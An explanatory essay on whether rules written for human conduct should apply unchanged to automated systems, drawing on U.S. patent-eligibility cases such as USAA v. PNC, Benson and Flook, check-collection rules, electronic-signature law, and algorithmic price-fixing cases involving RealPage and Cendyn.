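# Should rules written for human conduct apply unchanged to automated systems?

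## The question and the patent law needed to follow it

Lawmakers and judges made most legal rules with people in mind. Traffic law, for example, developed around drivers, and banking law around clerks who handled paper. When a machine takes over a job that people did, someone has to decide whether the old rule applies to it unchanged. Artificial intelligence has made that decision more pressing, but American courts have been working on one version of the problem since 1972 in patent law, the law of exclusive rights in inventions. People keep applying for patents on familiar practices that they have programmed a computer to carry out, and the courts have to decide whether the computer has turned the practice into something new.

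To deposit a check, a customer used to bring it to the bank, where a teller read the amount and account number, looked for mistakes and recorded the sum. USAA, which sells banking and insurance to American military families, moved most of this work onto the customer's phone. Its patent describes an app that prompts the customer to photograph the check, helps line up the shot, checks for errors, and then sends the picture to a bank computer that updates the balance. Earlier remote deposit systems needed a special scanner. USAA sued a rival, PNC Bank, for using its invention and won before a jury in Texas.

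In June 2025 the Federal Circuit overturned USAA's win in *United Services Automobile Association v. PNC Bank N.A.* (2025). It held that USAA had claimed the abstract idea of depositing a check, and abstract ideas can't be patented. In the judges' view, the app did what banks and their customers had always done (review the check, pick out the data, look for errors, store the result), and the phone was just the tool. They relied on their court's earlier ruling about cash machines that read scanned checks. According to Justia's *Content Extraction & Transmission, LLC v. Wells Fargo Bank* (2014), the patents in that case had 242 claims, most of them variations on scanning a document, recognizing information in it and storing the information.

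USAA (2026) told the Supreme Court that it had made a "genuine leap forward in financial technology" by becoming the first bank to let customers deposit checks by phone. Its petition, posted on Fed Circuit Blog's *United Services Automobile Association v. PNC Bank N.A.*, accused the appeals court of stretching a ban on patenting things like mathematical formulas to cover "concrete technological processes." The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on May 18, 2026, and USAA lost verdicts worth $222.9 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *High Court Passes On USAA Bid to Save Check Deposit Patents* (2026).

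Both sides described the app accurately. A phone deposit has the same steps and result as a deposit at the counter, but it also lets people do something they could not do before. Which description should apply depends on the rule's purpose. This is easier to see in the banking rules on checks than in the patent rules, because banking officials considered the same change and gave three different answers.

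### Three possible answers

A rule can transfer, meaning that it applies to the machine's act with no change in its wording or meaning. Officials can also adapt a rule, keeping its aim but changing its terms, or write a new one when no existing rule deals with the problem.

The Federal Reserve Board, which regulates how American banks collect checks, did all three in one document, *Availability of Funds and Collection of Checks* (2017). The Board had written the old rules for banks that moved paper checks, but by early 2017 the Reserve Banks were receiving over 99.99 percent of checks electronically.

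A bank that passes a check along makes certain promises, called warranties, to the banks that receive it, for instance that it has encoded the amount correctly. The official commentary on BankersOnline's *Sec. 229.34* extends these warranties to electronic checks unless the regulation specifies otherwise. The Board had to amend its regulation to bring this about, so even when an existing rule transfers, someone with authority may first have to announce it.

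The return deadline needed adapting. A bank that refuses to pay a check must return it quickly so that the depositor's bank does not pay out cash on a bad check. Under the main test in the old rule, the check had to arrive by 4 p.m. on the second business day. The Board moved the deadline to 2 p.m. It also let the depositor's bank claim for a late return only if it had made reasonable arrangements to accept returns electronically. The aim stayed the same, and the new terms gave the last banks still using paper a reason to switch.

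A customer who deposits a check by photo, unlike one who hands it to a teller, keeps the original and can try to cash it a second time. The old rules had never had to deal with this problem, so the Board wrote a new indemnity. If a store takes the original and its bank loses money because another bank has already paid out on the photo, the store's bank can recover from the bank that took the photo. According to K&L Gates' *Regulation CC Amendments Reallocate Risks of Remote Deposit* (2017), the store's bank has no claim if the original carries an endorsement that should have warned the bank not to accept it, such as "for mobile deposit only."

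The outcome seems to have depended each time on whether the photo changed what the rule protected. Accuracy matters as much in a digital file as on paper. Speed matters too, but faster speeds had become possible. Nobody had needed a rule to protect the physical uniqueness of a paper check, and that uniqueness had disappeared.

Legislators can also declare two things legally the same. In 2003 Congress created the "substitute check," a printout of a check's image, and made it the legal equivalent of the original. According to the Federal Reserve's *Frequently Asked Questions about Check 21*, ordinary check law protects customers whether they receive a substitute check or just a picture of a check on a bank statement, but only those who received a substitute check can use a special refund procedure.

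Most officials and judges try the first answer before the others. *Structuring Techlaw* (Crootof and Ard, 2021) sorts the options a little differently, into stretching existing law by analogy, writing new law, and rethinking the whole regime. It reports that legal actors "overwhelmingly favor" stretching. Stretching takes little effort, and people who disagree about a rule's purpose can still agree to apply it.

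Extending an old rule to a new technology can also go badly. Treaties of 1930 and 1936 held submarines to the rule for surface warships, which required a captain to ensure the safety of a merchant ship's passengers and crew before sinking it. Submarines had no room for these people, and navies widely ignored the rule in the Second World War. Refusing to extend a rule can look just as odd. In 1916 a federal court in Montana ruled that a statute ordering the forfeiture of wagons used to carry liquor into prohibited areas did not cover automobiles. Whether that was sensible depends on whether one thinks the statute was about wagons or about liquor. Crootof and Ard advise looking for the features that matter to the particular rule. For example, the fact that wagons and cars both have four wheels is relevant to a standard for axles but not to a speed limit.

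A rule can also stop fitting even though its wording has not changed. In *Technological "Disruption" of the Law's Imagined Scene*, Kaminski (2023) attributes this to new uses of technology, which can alter the typical setting that policymakers had in mind when they struck a balance. The old check rules are a fair example, since their drafters pictured paper in the mail. Brownsword and DiMatteo (2025) argue that some new technologies call for new law and others do not, and that reformers should first identify the precise challenge that the technology poses.

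### Patents, claims and section 101

Patent law has long barred people from patenting a basic idea or practice. If that rule applies unchanged to automated systems, running such a practice on a computer does not make it patentable.

A patent gives its owner the right to stop everyone else from making, using, selling or importing an invention in the United States, usually until 20 years after the application. Its most important part is the claims, the numbered sentences that state exactly what others may not do. Hickey (2022), in *Patent-Eligible Subject Matter Reform*, a report for Congress, compares them to the boundaries in a deed to land. The rest of the patent explains the invention. The wording of the claims mattered in USAA's case. Its lawyers argued that phone deposits had required "extremely non-obvious algorithms," and the judges replied that neither the claim nor the rest of the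 patent contained those algorithms. The claim covered a system "configured to" check for errors, but did not describe how the system would do it.

Section 101 of the Patent Act defines what kinds of things can be patented. Under its text in the U.S. Code, *Inventions patentable* (2017), anyone who invents or discovers a "new and useful process, machine, manufacture, or composition of matter," or an improvement on one, may obtain a patent if the Act's other conditions are met. These categories are very broad, and Congress has barely changed them since 1793, when the list had "art" instead of "process."

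That text does not mention abstract ideas, but the Supreme Court has long read three exceptions into the section: laws of nature, natural phenomena and abstract ideas, a category that includes mathematical formulas and basic business practices. The Court reasons that these are the "basic tools of scientific and technological work," and that a patent on one of them could impede everyone else's work. Since *Alice Corp. v. CLS Bank* in 2014, courts have applied the exceptions through a two-step test named after that case.

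Eligibility, then, is about whether a claim covers the right kind of thing. It is a separate matter whether the invention is any good. The applicant must also show that it is useful (a low bar), new and nonobvious, and must explain it well enough for others to use it. An invented claim helps to keep these apart:

> 1. A method of lending books, comprising: receiving a borrower's request at a computer; searching the borrower's record for overdue books; and approving the loan if the search finds none.

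If a library had been running a program in 1985 that did all three steps, the claim would fail for lack of novelty, because an earlier source already contained every element of it. If no such program existed, but librarians had always done these steps with a card index and computers were already searching other kinds of records, the claim would be new. It would also very likely be obvious, because it combines familiar elements in a known way with a predictable result.

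The claim as it stands meets the disclosure requirement, since any programmer could build what it describes. But if the last step were "approving the loan if the computer predicts that the borrower will return the book on time," and the application gave no method of prediction, a skilled reader would have to invent one, so the application would fail on disclosure.

Eligibility does not depend on any of these facts. An American court would very probably treat the claim as an abstract idea (lend to people who return their books) plus an ordinary computer. It would probably do the same if a librarian had invented a brilliant and entirely new rule for deciding whom to trust, because a new abstract idea is still an abstract idea. The paper clip, by contrast, is plainly eligible as a manufactured article, but nobody could patent it today because it is old.

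Courts do not always keep these requirements separate. Judges applying *Alice* ask whether the extra elements in a claim were already routine, which is much like asking whether the invention was obvious. Hickey lists this confusion among the standing complaints about the test. The overlap is old. Eligibility and novelty shared a single section until Congress split it in two in the Patent Act of 1952, according to the revision note on OpenJurist.

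### Who decides

An examiner at the US Patent and Trademark Office first checks the application against all of these requirements. A disappointed applicant can appeal to the Patent Trial and Appeal Board, a tribunal inside the same office, and then to the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit. Esfandiari (2026), in *Federal Circuit Affirms Section 101 Rejection of Pro Se Applicant's Bartering Method*, describes an applicant who pursued both appeals without a lawyer, seeking a patent on a computer-implemented method of bartering groceries and other goods for silver and gold. The Board upheld the examiner's rejection, and the Federal Circuit affirmed that decision on October 28, 2026.

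The Board also reviews patents that the Office has already issued. A challenger can request this through a proceeding called inter partes review, which is limited to novelty and obviousness. In such proceedings, the Board found the disputed claims in two of USAA's other check patents unpatentable as obvious. The Federal Circuit affirmed in early 2025, so its judges never had to decide whether those two patents were also abstract.

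District courts hear patent infringement suits. The defendant can argue that the patent is invalid, and because eligibility is a question of law, a judge can sometimes dismiss the case for ineligibility near the start. Esfandiari's *Federal Circuit Affirms Section 101 Dismissal Over Method for Treating Patients* (2026) covers one such dismissal, which the Federal Circuit upheld on October 16, 2026, in a suit over treating patients by remote device.

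The Federal Circuit hears all patent appeals from the district courts, and it owes the trial judge no deference on whether a claim is eligible. It reversed the judge in USAA's case, and in September 2026 it reversed a judge who had upheld claims on calculating profitability, according to Esfandiari's *CAFC Finds Profitability-Calculation Patent Claims Ineligible* (2026).

The Supreme Court can review the Federal Circuit's decisions, but it chooses its cases and has mostly declined those on patent eligibility. For now, the Federal Circuit's rulings on the issue are usually final. Hickey found that by 2022 the Court had repeatedly turned down requests to revisit eligibility, including requests from Federal Circuit judges. *SCOTUS Denies Two Petitions Challenging Federal Circuit's Section 101 Analysis* (Brachmann, 2026) reports two more refusals on November 16, 2026, six months after the Court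 refused USAA's petition.

### Why the patent record is useful

Patent law contains more rulings than almost any other body of law on whether a computer changes the character of what people were already doing, though it settles who may own a practice and leaves open who may carry it out. The dispute has lasted more than fifty years and produced hundreds of appeals. Thomson Reuters' *Inventions patentable* (2020), an annotated version of the statute, listed 2,134 notes of decisions under section 101. One decision can generate several notes, and many notes concern genes, drugs or usefulness, so the total gives only a rough idea of how much judges have written.

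The material is also easier to compare than most. Every case includes a written claim that shows exactly which act the judges were considering and what part the computer played in it. The statute's list of eligible things has stayed the same throughout, so when similar claims were decided differently in different decades, this was mostly due to the judges.

Congress may still change the law through the Patent Eligibility Restoration Act of 2025, a bill that would rewrite section 101 and remove all the judge-made exceptions, including the one for abstract ideas. Crane (2026) examines the bill from a medical perspective in *PERA*.

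## The case for treating a machine like the person it replaces

American law forbids a bank to refuse someone a loan because of race. Suppose a bank replaces its loan officers with a scoring program, and the program turns down Black applicants whom it would have accepted if they were white. Few people would think that Congress has to pass a new law before the bank has done anything wrong. The reasoning behind that reaction is an argument with three premises:

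1. The rule aims at an effect, whoever or whatever causes it.
2. The machine's act has that effect to the same degree as the person's act.
3. A different rule for the machine would favor one way of doing the work over another.

So the rule should transfer.

Fair-lending law exists so that people can borrow on equal terms. An applicant who is refused a mortgage loses the house whether a clerk or a program made the decision. Exempting programs would also give prejudiced lenders a reason to automate.

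The premises don't always hold, though. Some rules depend on what a person intended or how an official used discretion, so they are hard to describe as aiming only at an effect. Machines also act on a scale that people can't match, and many individually harmless acts may together do harm. Even a single act may differ, since a customer who deposits a check by photograph can try to cash the paper check again. The worry about favoring one way of working also depends on the government having no preference, but sometimes it has one, as the Federal Reserve did when it rewrote the rule on returned checks.

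### A guy named Bob

A popular short version of the argument comes from *Should We Fear The Things That Go Beep In the Night* (Ohlhausen, 2017), a speech she gave as acting chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Ohlhausen imagined competitors who all give their confidential pricing plans to one outside software firm, whose algorithm then recommends prices that suit the whole industry. To decide whether this is legal, she suggested replacing the word "algorithm" with "a guy named Bob." Competitors may not give Bob their secret plans and let him tell everyone what to charge, so they probably may not do it through an algorithm either.

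The test also lets software read the prices on competitors' signs if Bob may read them. Ohlhausen doubted that lawful conduct would become unlawful because a computer did it. She recalled that a group of airlines got into trouble in 1993 for signaling fares to one another through a shared reservation system. The enforcers and the court had no difficulty with the case, because an agreement on prices is illegal whether the parties make it by phone, algorithm or Morse code.

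Imagining a person, Bob, in the machine's place is useful because most people already have firm views about what Bob may do. The test helps less when no person could do the machine's job. Nobody can check a thousand competitors' prices every minute, so intuitions about people may be of little use in judging a program that does.

Four federal agencies took a similar position on a much wider range of laws in 2023. Chopra, Clarke and colleagues wrote in *Joint Statement on Enforcement Efforts Against Discrimination and Bias in Automated Systems* that existing legal authorities apply to automated systems "just as they apply to other practices." Their examples included housing law, which the Justice Department had applied to software that screens tenants, and disability law, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission had applied to software that assesses job applicants. The Consumer Financial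 Protection Bureau had told lenders that they could not excuse a violation by saying their credit software was too complex, opaque or new. Otherwise, a lender could avoid its duty to explain why it refused someone credit by using software that nobody understands.

The statement created no rights or duties, and its four signatories have since left office, but the statutes behind it don't depend on who holds those offices. An old rule applied to machines also keeps its weaknesses. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against "disparate impact," meaning practices that unintentionally hit one group harder. Much algorithmic bias is of this kind, and the order weakened federal enforcement against both biased software and biased human procedures.

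### Neutrality as a goal

In *The Reasonable Robot* (2020), the law professor and physician Ryan Abbott builds a general theory on the principle that law should not favor people over machines or machines over people, which Abbott calls AI legal neutrality. Abbott defends the principle as a way to promote human welfare and doesn't think machines deserve equal treatment for their own sake. If a person and a machine would do a job equally well, the law shouldn't push businesses toward either, and if one would do it better, the law shouldn't hold it back.

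Abbott's clearest example is tax law, under which an American employer pays Social Security and Medicare taxes on a worker's wages but owes nothing comparable when a machine does the work. A company may therefore automate a job just to save the tax, even if a person does it equally well. Accident law can have the opposite effect. A human driver who hits someone is usually liable only for careless driving, while the maker of a defective machine can be liable without any carelessness. Abbott would judge a machine that replaces a person by the ordinary standard of care, so that the law does not discourage the use of a safer driver. Once machines are reliably better, Abbott would hold people to the machine's standard.

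Both examples support the premise about favoring one way of working, but neither supports leaving the rule unchanged. The tax on wages is already worded the same for everyone, but it favors machines because only people earn wages, so Congress would have to rewrite it to make it neutral. Transfer keeps a rule's wording and meaning constant, whereas Abbott wants to keep the incentives constant, and a legislature can't always do both.

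Another objection to neutrality is that the choice between people and machines may matter in itself. A legislature might want human judges or teachers even if software did equally well on every available measure. Abbott's principle works best as a default, and anyone who departs from it should have to give a reason.

Lawyers argued over the same question about the internet before AI became the main example. Frank Easterbrook, a federal appeals judge, told a 1996 conference on the law of cyberspace that the subject made about as much sense as "the law of the horse." Courts have decided many cases about selling horses, racing them and being kicked by them, but a course that collected these cases would not teach the principles of contract or injury law. Easterbrook thought lawyers should learn the general rules and apply them to the specialty. He also warned against tailoring law to a technology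 that lawmakers barely understood. He preferred clear rules and well-defined property rights, which would let people online make their own bargains.

Lawrence Lessig, then a law professor at Harvard, replied in 1999 with *The Law of the Horse: What Cyberlaw Might Teach*. One of its examples was the law against selling pornography to children. A shop clerk can see that a customer is ten years old, and much of the law's force depends on this. Website operators in the 1990s couldn't see their visitors, so the same statute protected children less online. Lawmakers had to accept the loss or change something else, perhaps by getting browsers to signal that a child was using them. Lessig argued more broadly that software design regulates behavior alongside law, markets and social norms, and that old rules often rely on physical constraints that nobody wrote down.

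Easterbrook's advice to apply general law is a sensible starting point, since most disputes about a horse are disputes about a sale or an injury. Lessig gave a reason to check the premise that a machine's act has the same effect as a person's. Checking it means asking how the rule depended on the setting it was written for.

### Rules that do not name the tool

A technology-neutral rule specifies a result or a kind of conduct but not the tool, so it would forbid obtaining money by deception rather than sending a false telegram. Neutral rules are easy to apply to new tools, but many older rules specify a tool because their drafters knew of only one. Laws that require a signed writing for certain contracts, such as sales of land, are the standard example.

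Drafters of electronic commerce law dealt with legal requirements for paper documents through functional equivalence. They asked what paper had done for people and accepted any electronic method that did the same job. The United Nations commission on trade law's *Model Law on Electronic Commerce* (1996) set out this approach and treated each function of paper separately. If a law requires writing, the information must be accessible for later use. A signature must identify the signer and show approval of the contents. If a law requires an original document, the information must be unaltered since it reached its final form. An email can easily meet the requirement for writing without meeting the one for an original.

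The Uniform Law Commission drafted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) in 1999, and every American state except New York has adopted it. Under the Act, nobody may deny a record or signature legal effect "solely because it is in electronic form." Because of the word "solely," other objections still apply, so a forged electronic signature is as invalid as a forged ink one. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 has a similar rule.

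Both laws make exceptions where the drafters doubted that the functions were equivalent. UETA doesn't cover wills, for which the law has long relied on witnesses and ceremony. E-SIGN excludes notices that a utility will cut off someone's water or heat, or that a landlord will evict a tenant. A tenant could miss an email about an eviction but would probably see a notice on the door.

Section 14 of UETA covers programs that make contracts by themselves. Contract law requires agreement between the parties, which is hard to identify when a retailer's stock program orders goods from a supplier's sales program with no person involved. The act calls such programs "electronic agents" and provides that they can form a contract even if "no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. Despite the name, the program is a tool, and the retailer is bound because it agreed by putting the program to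 work. Deciding whose act a machine's behavior counts as is called attribution, and it lets the rest of contract law apply to these contracts.

UETA also adapts one rule for automated systems. A customer who types 100 instead of 10 can sometimes undo the order if the program offered no chance to catch the mistake and the customer reports it promptly. The drafters noticed that customers used to deal with a human clerk, who might have asked, "Are you sure?"

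This approach is less certain to work when many autonomous programs deal with one another. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, argue that existing legal processes are too slow to work out who is responsible when AI agents from several organizations act together, and they propose a registry that ties each agent to a legal person. Yet they also cite *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), in which a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The old rule was enough in that case, which involved one company and one chatbot. The case for a registry is stronger where investigators can't tell whose agent did what, which is a problem of evidence more than of legal principle.

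### Why a price-fixing case needs an agreement

Pricing software is a hard test for the argument because the most popular statement of the argument was about pricing software.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, passed in 1890, forbids every "contract, combination . . . or conspiracy, in restraint of trade." Courts read this as a ban on unreasonable restraints. An agreement between competitors to fix prices is automatically illegal. Judges evaluate most other agreements under the "rule of reason," studying the market and weighing harm to competition against benefits. Section 1 covers only agreements, so a company that sets its own prices does not violate it just because those prices are high or match its competitors'.

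Ohlhausen explained this with three gas stations at the only stoplight in a desert town in 1970, with no other gas for 150 miles. Every Monday at 6 a.m., the first owner raises the price on the sign by five cents, then lowers it again at 10, without ever speaking to the other owners. If the other two eventually follow and all three keep the higher price, drivers pay more but nobody has broken the law, whereas the owners would have committed a crime if they had discussed it.

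Drivers pay the same extra five cents in both versions, so the effect on price can't by itself explain why the law treats them differently. Part of the reason is that judges have no sensible way to prohibit silent coordination. They would have to order the owners to ignore a sign that everyone in town can see, or else set the price of gas themselves. Ohlhausen added that silent coordination often collapses without intervention. It needs identical products, few sellers, frequent small sales and visible prices, and without these a seller usually starts offering a discount. An agreement can keep prices up when these conditions are missing, so the law targets agreements, and enforcers rely mainly on merger control to keep markets from becoming like the desert town.

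Software could weaken this arrangement by carrying confidential information between competitors, as Bob does. It could also help competitors coordinate without an intermediary like him. McSweeny (2017) warned of the second possibility in *Algorithms and Coordinated Effects*, a day before Ohlhausen's speech, when both served on the FTC.

### Apartments and hotel rooms

RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends apartment rents. The Justice Department sued it in August 2024 and later added six property managers as defendants. According to the department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), landlords gave the software confidential data on leases, renewals and expected occupancy, and RealPage used the data to recommend rents to competing landlords. The software also had "guardrails" that overrode its ordinary calculations in ways that tended to raise rents. The case closely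 resembles Ohlhausen's hypothetical, and the government brought it under existing law.

RealPage settled in November 2025 without paying damages or admitting wrongdoing (Fortune, 2025). *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* (Dixon, 2026) reported the judge's approval on May 19, 2026. The settlement binds RealPage but sets no precedent on whether its software broke the law. North Carolina has continued its own case (WSOC-TV), and in June 2026 the landlord LivCor settled with nine states for $7 million (MLex, *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation*, 2026).

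The ban on sharing competitors' secrets applied to RealPage's software as it would to a person, but the settlement needed a new remedy. A court can order a human consultant to stop sharing secrets, but it can't order the consultant to remember only those that are at least a year old. The settlement can set that kind of limit because it separates training a model from running it. When the software recommends a rent, it generally may not use competitors' confidential data. When RealPage trains the model, it may use such data if they are at least 12 months old and don't come from active leases, and its current models may not learn geographic differences finer than a state. RealPage also may not make it hard for landlords to reject a recommendation, and any limit on price changes must apply equally to increases and decreases.

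The hotel cases are harder, partly because two appeals courts considered the same vendor and reached different results. The vendor, Cendyn, sells software that recommends room rates. Guests in Las Vegas sued Cendyn and several hotels on the Strip, which had adopted the software one by one between 2004 and about 2014. Hotels could reject the recommendations, but Cendyn advertised that they accepted 90 percent of them.

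In *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC*, hotel guests first claimed that the hotels had agreed among themselves to follow Cendyn's software. The trial judge found too little evidence of that in the complaint, and the guests dropped the claim on appeal. They kept a second claim, that the hotels' separate license agreements with Cendyn had together raised prices. The Ninth Circuit rejected it in 2025, reasoning that the licenses were agreements but did not limit how any hotel could compete for guests. The judges compared Cendyn to a tax adviser, and to a market research firm that tells several hotels that their guests like to sleep late. The guests had not alleged that Cendyn shared one hotel's confidential data with another, and the court noted that its analysis might change if they had. It also left open what happens when a company gives a third party binding power to set its prices.

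The American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Asks En Banc Ninth Circuit to Reconsider Panel's Algorithmic Collusion Opinion* objected that the ruling would exempt from scrutiny a common practice that experts agree can raise prices. On April 20, 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, according to Bloomberg Law's *High Court Turns Away Price-Fixing Case Against Vegas Hotels* (2026), so *Gibson* remains the law in the western states.

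Three months later, in *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* (2026), the Third Circuit revived a similar suit against Cendyn and several Atlantic City casino-hotels. These guests did allege that the software pooled the hotels' confidential data. They also alleged that Cendyn scored hotels on how often they overrode its prices, and that one of its executives had urged hotels to avoid a "race to the bottom." Between 2017 and 2019 the hotels' occupancy fell 8 percent while their room revenue rose about 22 percent. The trial judge had found no sign of an agreement and wanted more detail on how the algorithm used the data. The appeals court thought it unfair to ask guests to explain proprietary software before they had seen any of the company's documents. It quoted the Bob test and sent the case back.

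Part of the court's reasoning is open to doubt. The judges argued that a casino-hotel with empty rooms should cut its rates to bring in gamblers, and that apart from collusion they could "think of no other explanation" for the hotels' failure to do so. But the state reports they cited show that gambling fell from about 72 to 55 percent of the industry's revenue between 2017 and 2019, while rooms rose from 11 to 19 percent. Higher room rates may have caused some of that shift, but a hotel that was earning less from gambling might also have had an independent reason to charge more for rooms. The guests will have to address that possibility when they try to prove their case.

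A&O Shearman's *Third Circuit permits algorithmic pricing case against Atlantic City hotels to proceed* describes the two rulings as opposite conclusions, and Goerlich, Powell and colleagues (2026), in *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Casino-Hotels*, think the disagreement could bring the issue to the Supreme Court. The disagreement may be narrower than that, because the Las Vegas guests had dropped the claim that the Atlantic City guests won on and never alleged pooled data. Both courts treated the software as they would have treated a human adviser, one who kept each client's secrets in Las Vegas but allegedly did not in Atlantic City. A judge can use the Bob test to decide which rule to apply, but someone still has to find out what the software did, which is harder when its workings are a trade secret.

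### California's new statute

In October 2025, California amended its antitrust law, the Cartwright Act. The California Legislature's *AB-325 Cartwright Act* (2025), which took effect on January 1, 2026, prohibits using or distributing a "common pricing algorithm" as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade. The state's Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill, pointing out that this was already illegal. Cecilia Aguiar-Curry, who wrote the bill, replied that AI had created a new way to hide collusion, according to the Daily Journal's *Lawsuit claims AI helped drive up California gas prices*.

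The statute makes two changes. It is now illegal to use or distribute a common pricing algorithm and also coerce someone into adopting its recommended price, whether or not competitors have agreed on anything. The statute also lowers the pleading standard in all Cartwright Act cases, so plaintiffs must allege facts that make a conspiracy plausible but need not allege facts that tend to rule out independent action. Federal courts may or may not follow this pleading rule when they hear California claims, according to Morgan Lewis' *California's Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Amendments to the Cartwright Act Take Effect* (2026).

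AB 325 is surprisingly neutral for a law about algorithms. It defines a common pricing algorithm as "any methodology" that two or more people use and that draws on competitor data to influence a price. A computer is only one example, so a method worked out by hand in a notebook would also qualify. The law's easier pleading rule covers price-fixing by handshake as well as by software. An earlier draft, published by the California Legislature (2025), would have banned any pricing algorithm that used or had trained on competitors' nonpublic data, even without proof of a conspiracy. Dropping that ban from the final version removed the strongest reason to complain that the state was singling out one way of setting prices.

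One of the first suits to rely on the new law concerns gas stations. ArentFox Schiff's *California's New Algorithmic Pricing Law Is Focus of Gas Station Antitrust Lawsuit* notes that the plaintiffs sued only under state law, whose pleading rule is easier to meet than the Sherman Act's.

### When there is no Bob

None of these developments covers sellers who each buy or build their own software, share nothing and promise nothing. Their case weakens the premise that a machine's act has the same effect, to the same degree, as a person's. The law can tolerate sellers silently following each other's prices if the practice usually breaks down. But a program that constantly checks rivals' prices and matches a discount within minutes removes much of the reward for discounting, so high prices may last in markets where people would have gone back to competing.

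There is some evidence that pricing software can keep prices above competitive levels, as human collusion does. Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello (2020) had simple learning programs set prices against each other in a simulated market. Without any means of communicating, the programs learned to charge more than competitive prices and to punish a price cut with a temporary price war before returning to the higher level. Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu (2024) studied gas stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. In places with two competing stations, profit margins rose only if both adopted the software. There was no public record of adoption, so the researchers inferred it from sudden changes in stations' pricing.

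MacKay and Weinstein (2022), in *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response*, argue that a single company with a better algorithm can cause prices to rise in a competitive market, and that antitrust law can't solve the problem because nobody has colluded. However, Miklós-Thal and Tucker (2019), whose work the Third Circuit cited, found that better demand forecasts can tempt companies to undercut each other when customers would pay most.

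Ohlhausen replied that if the gas station owners bought binoculars to read each other's signs, coordination would get easier, but nobody would ban binoculars. She said enforcers could instead consider the improved view when judging a merger. This reply is fair as long as the binoculars make only a modest difference.

The old worry that courts have no workable remedy when sellers watch each other's prices also looks weaker with software. A judge can't order an owner not to notice the sign across the street, but can order a company to remove an input from its program, as the RealPage settlement does for confidential data. An order to remove public prices would be a much bigger step. It would stop stores from using software to match each other's sales, which shoppers like, while owners who check rivals' prices themselves could continue. That would be the kind of separate rule for machines that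 supporters of equal treatment oppose. Whether the rule would be worthwhile depends mostly on how much prices rise when every seller has the software, which economists have so far measured in only a few markets.

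## The Supreme Court on old practices run on a computer, from Benson to Alice

Under the Bob test, software may do whatever a human adviser may do. The Supreme Court has considered a similar question about patents. If nobody could patent a practice when people did it by hand, can someone patent it once a computer does it? The Court answered mainly through six decisions between 1972 and 2014, and inventors won only one of them.

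### Benson and the pencil

People write numbers in decimal, but computers calculate in binary, which uses only the digits 0 and 1. Programmers also use an intermediate form, binary-coded decimal, which writes each decimal digit separately in binary. The number 53 is 0101 0011 in binary-coded decimal (a 5 followed by a 3) and 110101 in pure binary. The government's lawyer told the Supreme Court at oral argument that much of the data people fed into computers needed converting. Gary Benson and a co-inventor applied for a patent on a quick way to convert binary-coded decimal to pure binary.

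Their shortcut works because ten is eight plus two, and a computer can multiply a binary number by two or eight just by shifting its digits left. To convert 53, the computer shifts the tens digit, 5 (101 in binary), one place to get 10 (1010) and three places to get 40 (101000). It then adds both to the units digit, 3, to get 110101.

In *Gottschalk v. Benson* (1972), all six participating justices refused a patent on a method for converting binary-coded decimal numbers to pure binary. They observed that a person could do the conversion mentally with a small table. The inventors had reordered the usual arithmetic, changed the notation for some multipliers and taken subtotals after each step. The method also needed no new machinery, since it could run on computers "long in use."

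The justices counted mental processes among the basic tools that everyone needs, and they worried about how much a patent on this one would block others from using, a concern lawyers call pre-emption. Benson's claims named no purpose, so they would have covered the conversion inside a program that ran a train, checked driver's licenses or searched law books. They would also have covered its use on machines not yet invented. The Court compared the case to Samuel Morse's. In 1854 Morse kept his patent on the telegraph but lost a claim to every use of electromagnetism for printing at a distance. That claim would have let him block a later inventor who found a simpler and better way to do it.

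The only real limit in Benson's claims was the digital computer, and the Court thought this limited nothing because the formula had no substantial use anywhere else. That reasoning is hard to reconcile with the remark about mental arithmetic. Hardly anyone had had a reason to do this conversion by hand, so the patent would have restricted computing more than human thought. Six years later, the Court conceded that it was "not entirely clear" why having only one practical use should count for or against a method.

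The remark drew on an idea older than computers. Under the mental-steps doctrine, courts refused patents on processes that consisted of thinking or whose only new element was a calculation. Justice John Paul Stevens recounted its history in his dissent in *Diamond v. Diehr* (1981). In the late 1960s the Court of Customs and Patent Appeals, which then heard appeals from the Patent Office, abandoned the doctrine. It ruled that a process people could do in their heads might be patentable if a machine could also do it, and that a computer with a new program was physically a new machine. The same court approved Benson's claims, and the Supreme Court reversed that ruling without discussing the doctrine, though the official summary of the decision described the method as "mathematical calculations or mental steps."

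Asking whether a person could do the work with pencil and paper is a good way to spot a claim to pure calculation, but it can't be the whole test. Given enough time and paper, a person could work through any computer program, so a strict version of the test would bar every software patent. The justices in *Benson* denied that their decision did this. The test also ignores speed, since it treats a calculation that takes a microsecond the same as one that takes a month.

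The justices said Congress should decide whether programs in general deserved patents. A presidential commission had advised against such patents in 1966, partly because the Patent Office could not reliably search existing programs.

### A formula in a factory

Refineries and chemical plants set off an alarm when a temperature or pressure passes a limit. A fixed limit works while the plant is running steadily, but during start-up the normal temperature changes and the limit has to change with it. Dale Flook devised a formula for updating it:

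> New base = old base × (1 − F) + current reading × F
>
> Alarm limit = new base + safety margin

F is the weight, between 0 and 1, given to the latest reading. Suppose the old base is 400 degrees, the margin is 50, F is 0.8 and the thermometer now reads 425. The new base is 420, so the limit rises from 450 to 470, and the next update starts from 420.

Plant operators were already measuring temperatures, recalculating alarm limits and using computers to monitor the process. Only the formula was new, and although an operator could work it out with a pencil, its main use was in a computer that adjusted the alarm automatically. Flook's claims were also narrower than Benson's. They covered only the catalytic conversion of hydrocarbons, so anyone could still use the formula for other purposes.

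The Court still refused the patent, by six votes to three, in *Parker v. Flook* (1978). The justices assumed that Flook had discovered the formula but treated it as if it were already known. They looked for "some other inventive concept in its application" and found none. Adjusting the alarm after the calculation did not count, because a competent drafter could add a step like that to almost any formula. Otherwise someone could have patented the Pythagorean theorem by adding an instruction to use it in surveying. Limiting the formula to one industry did not make it patentable either.

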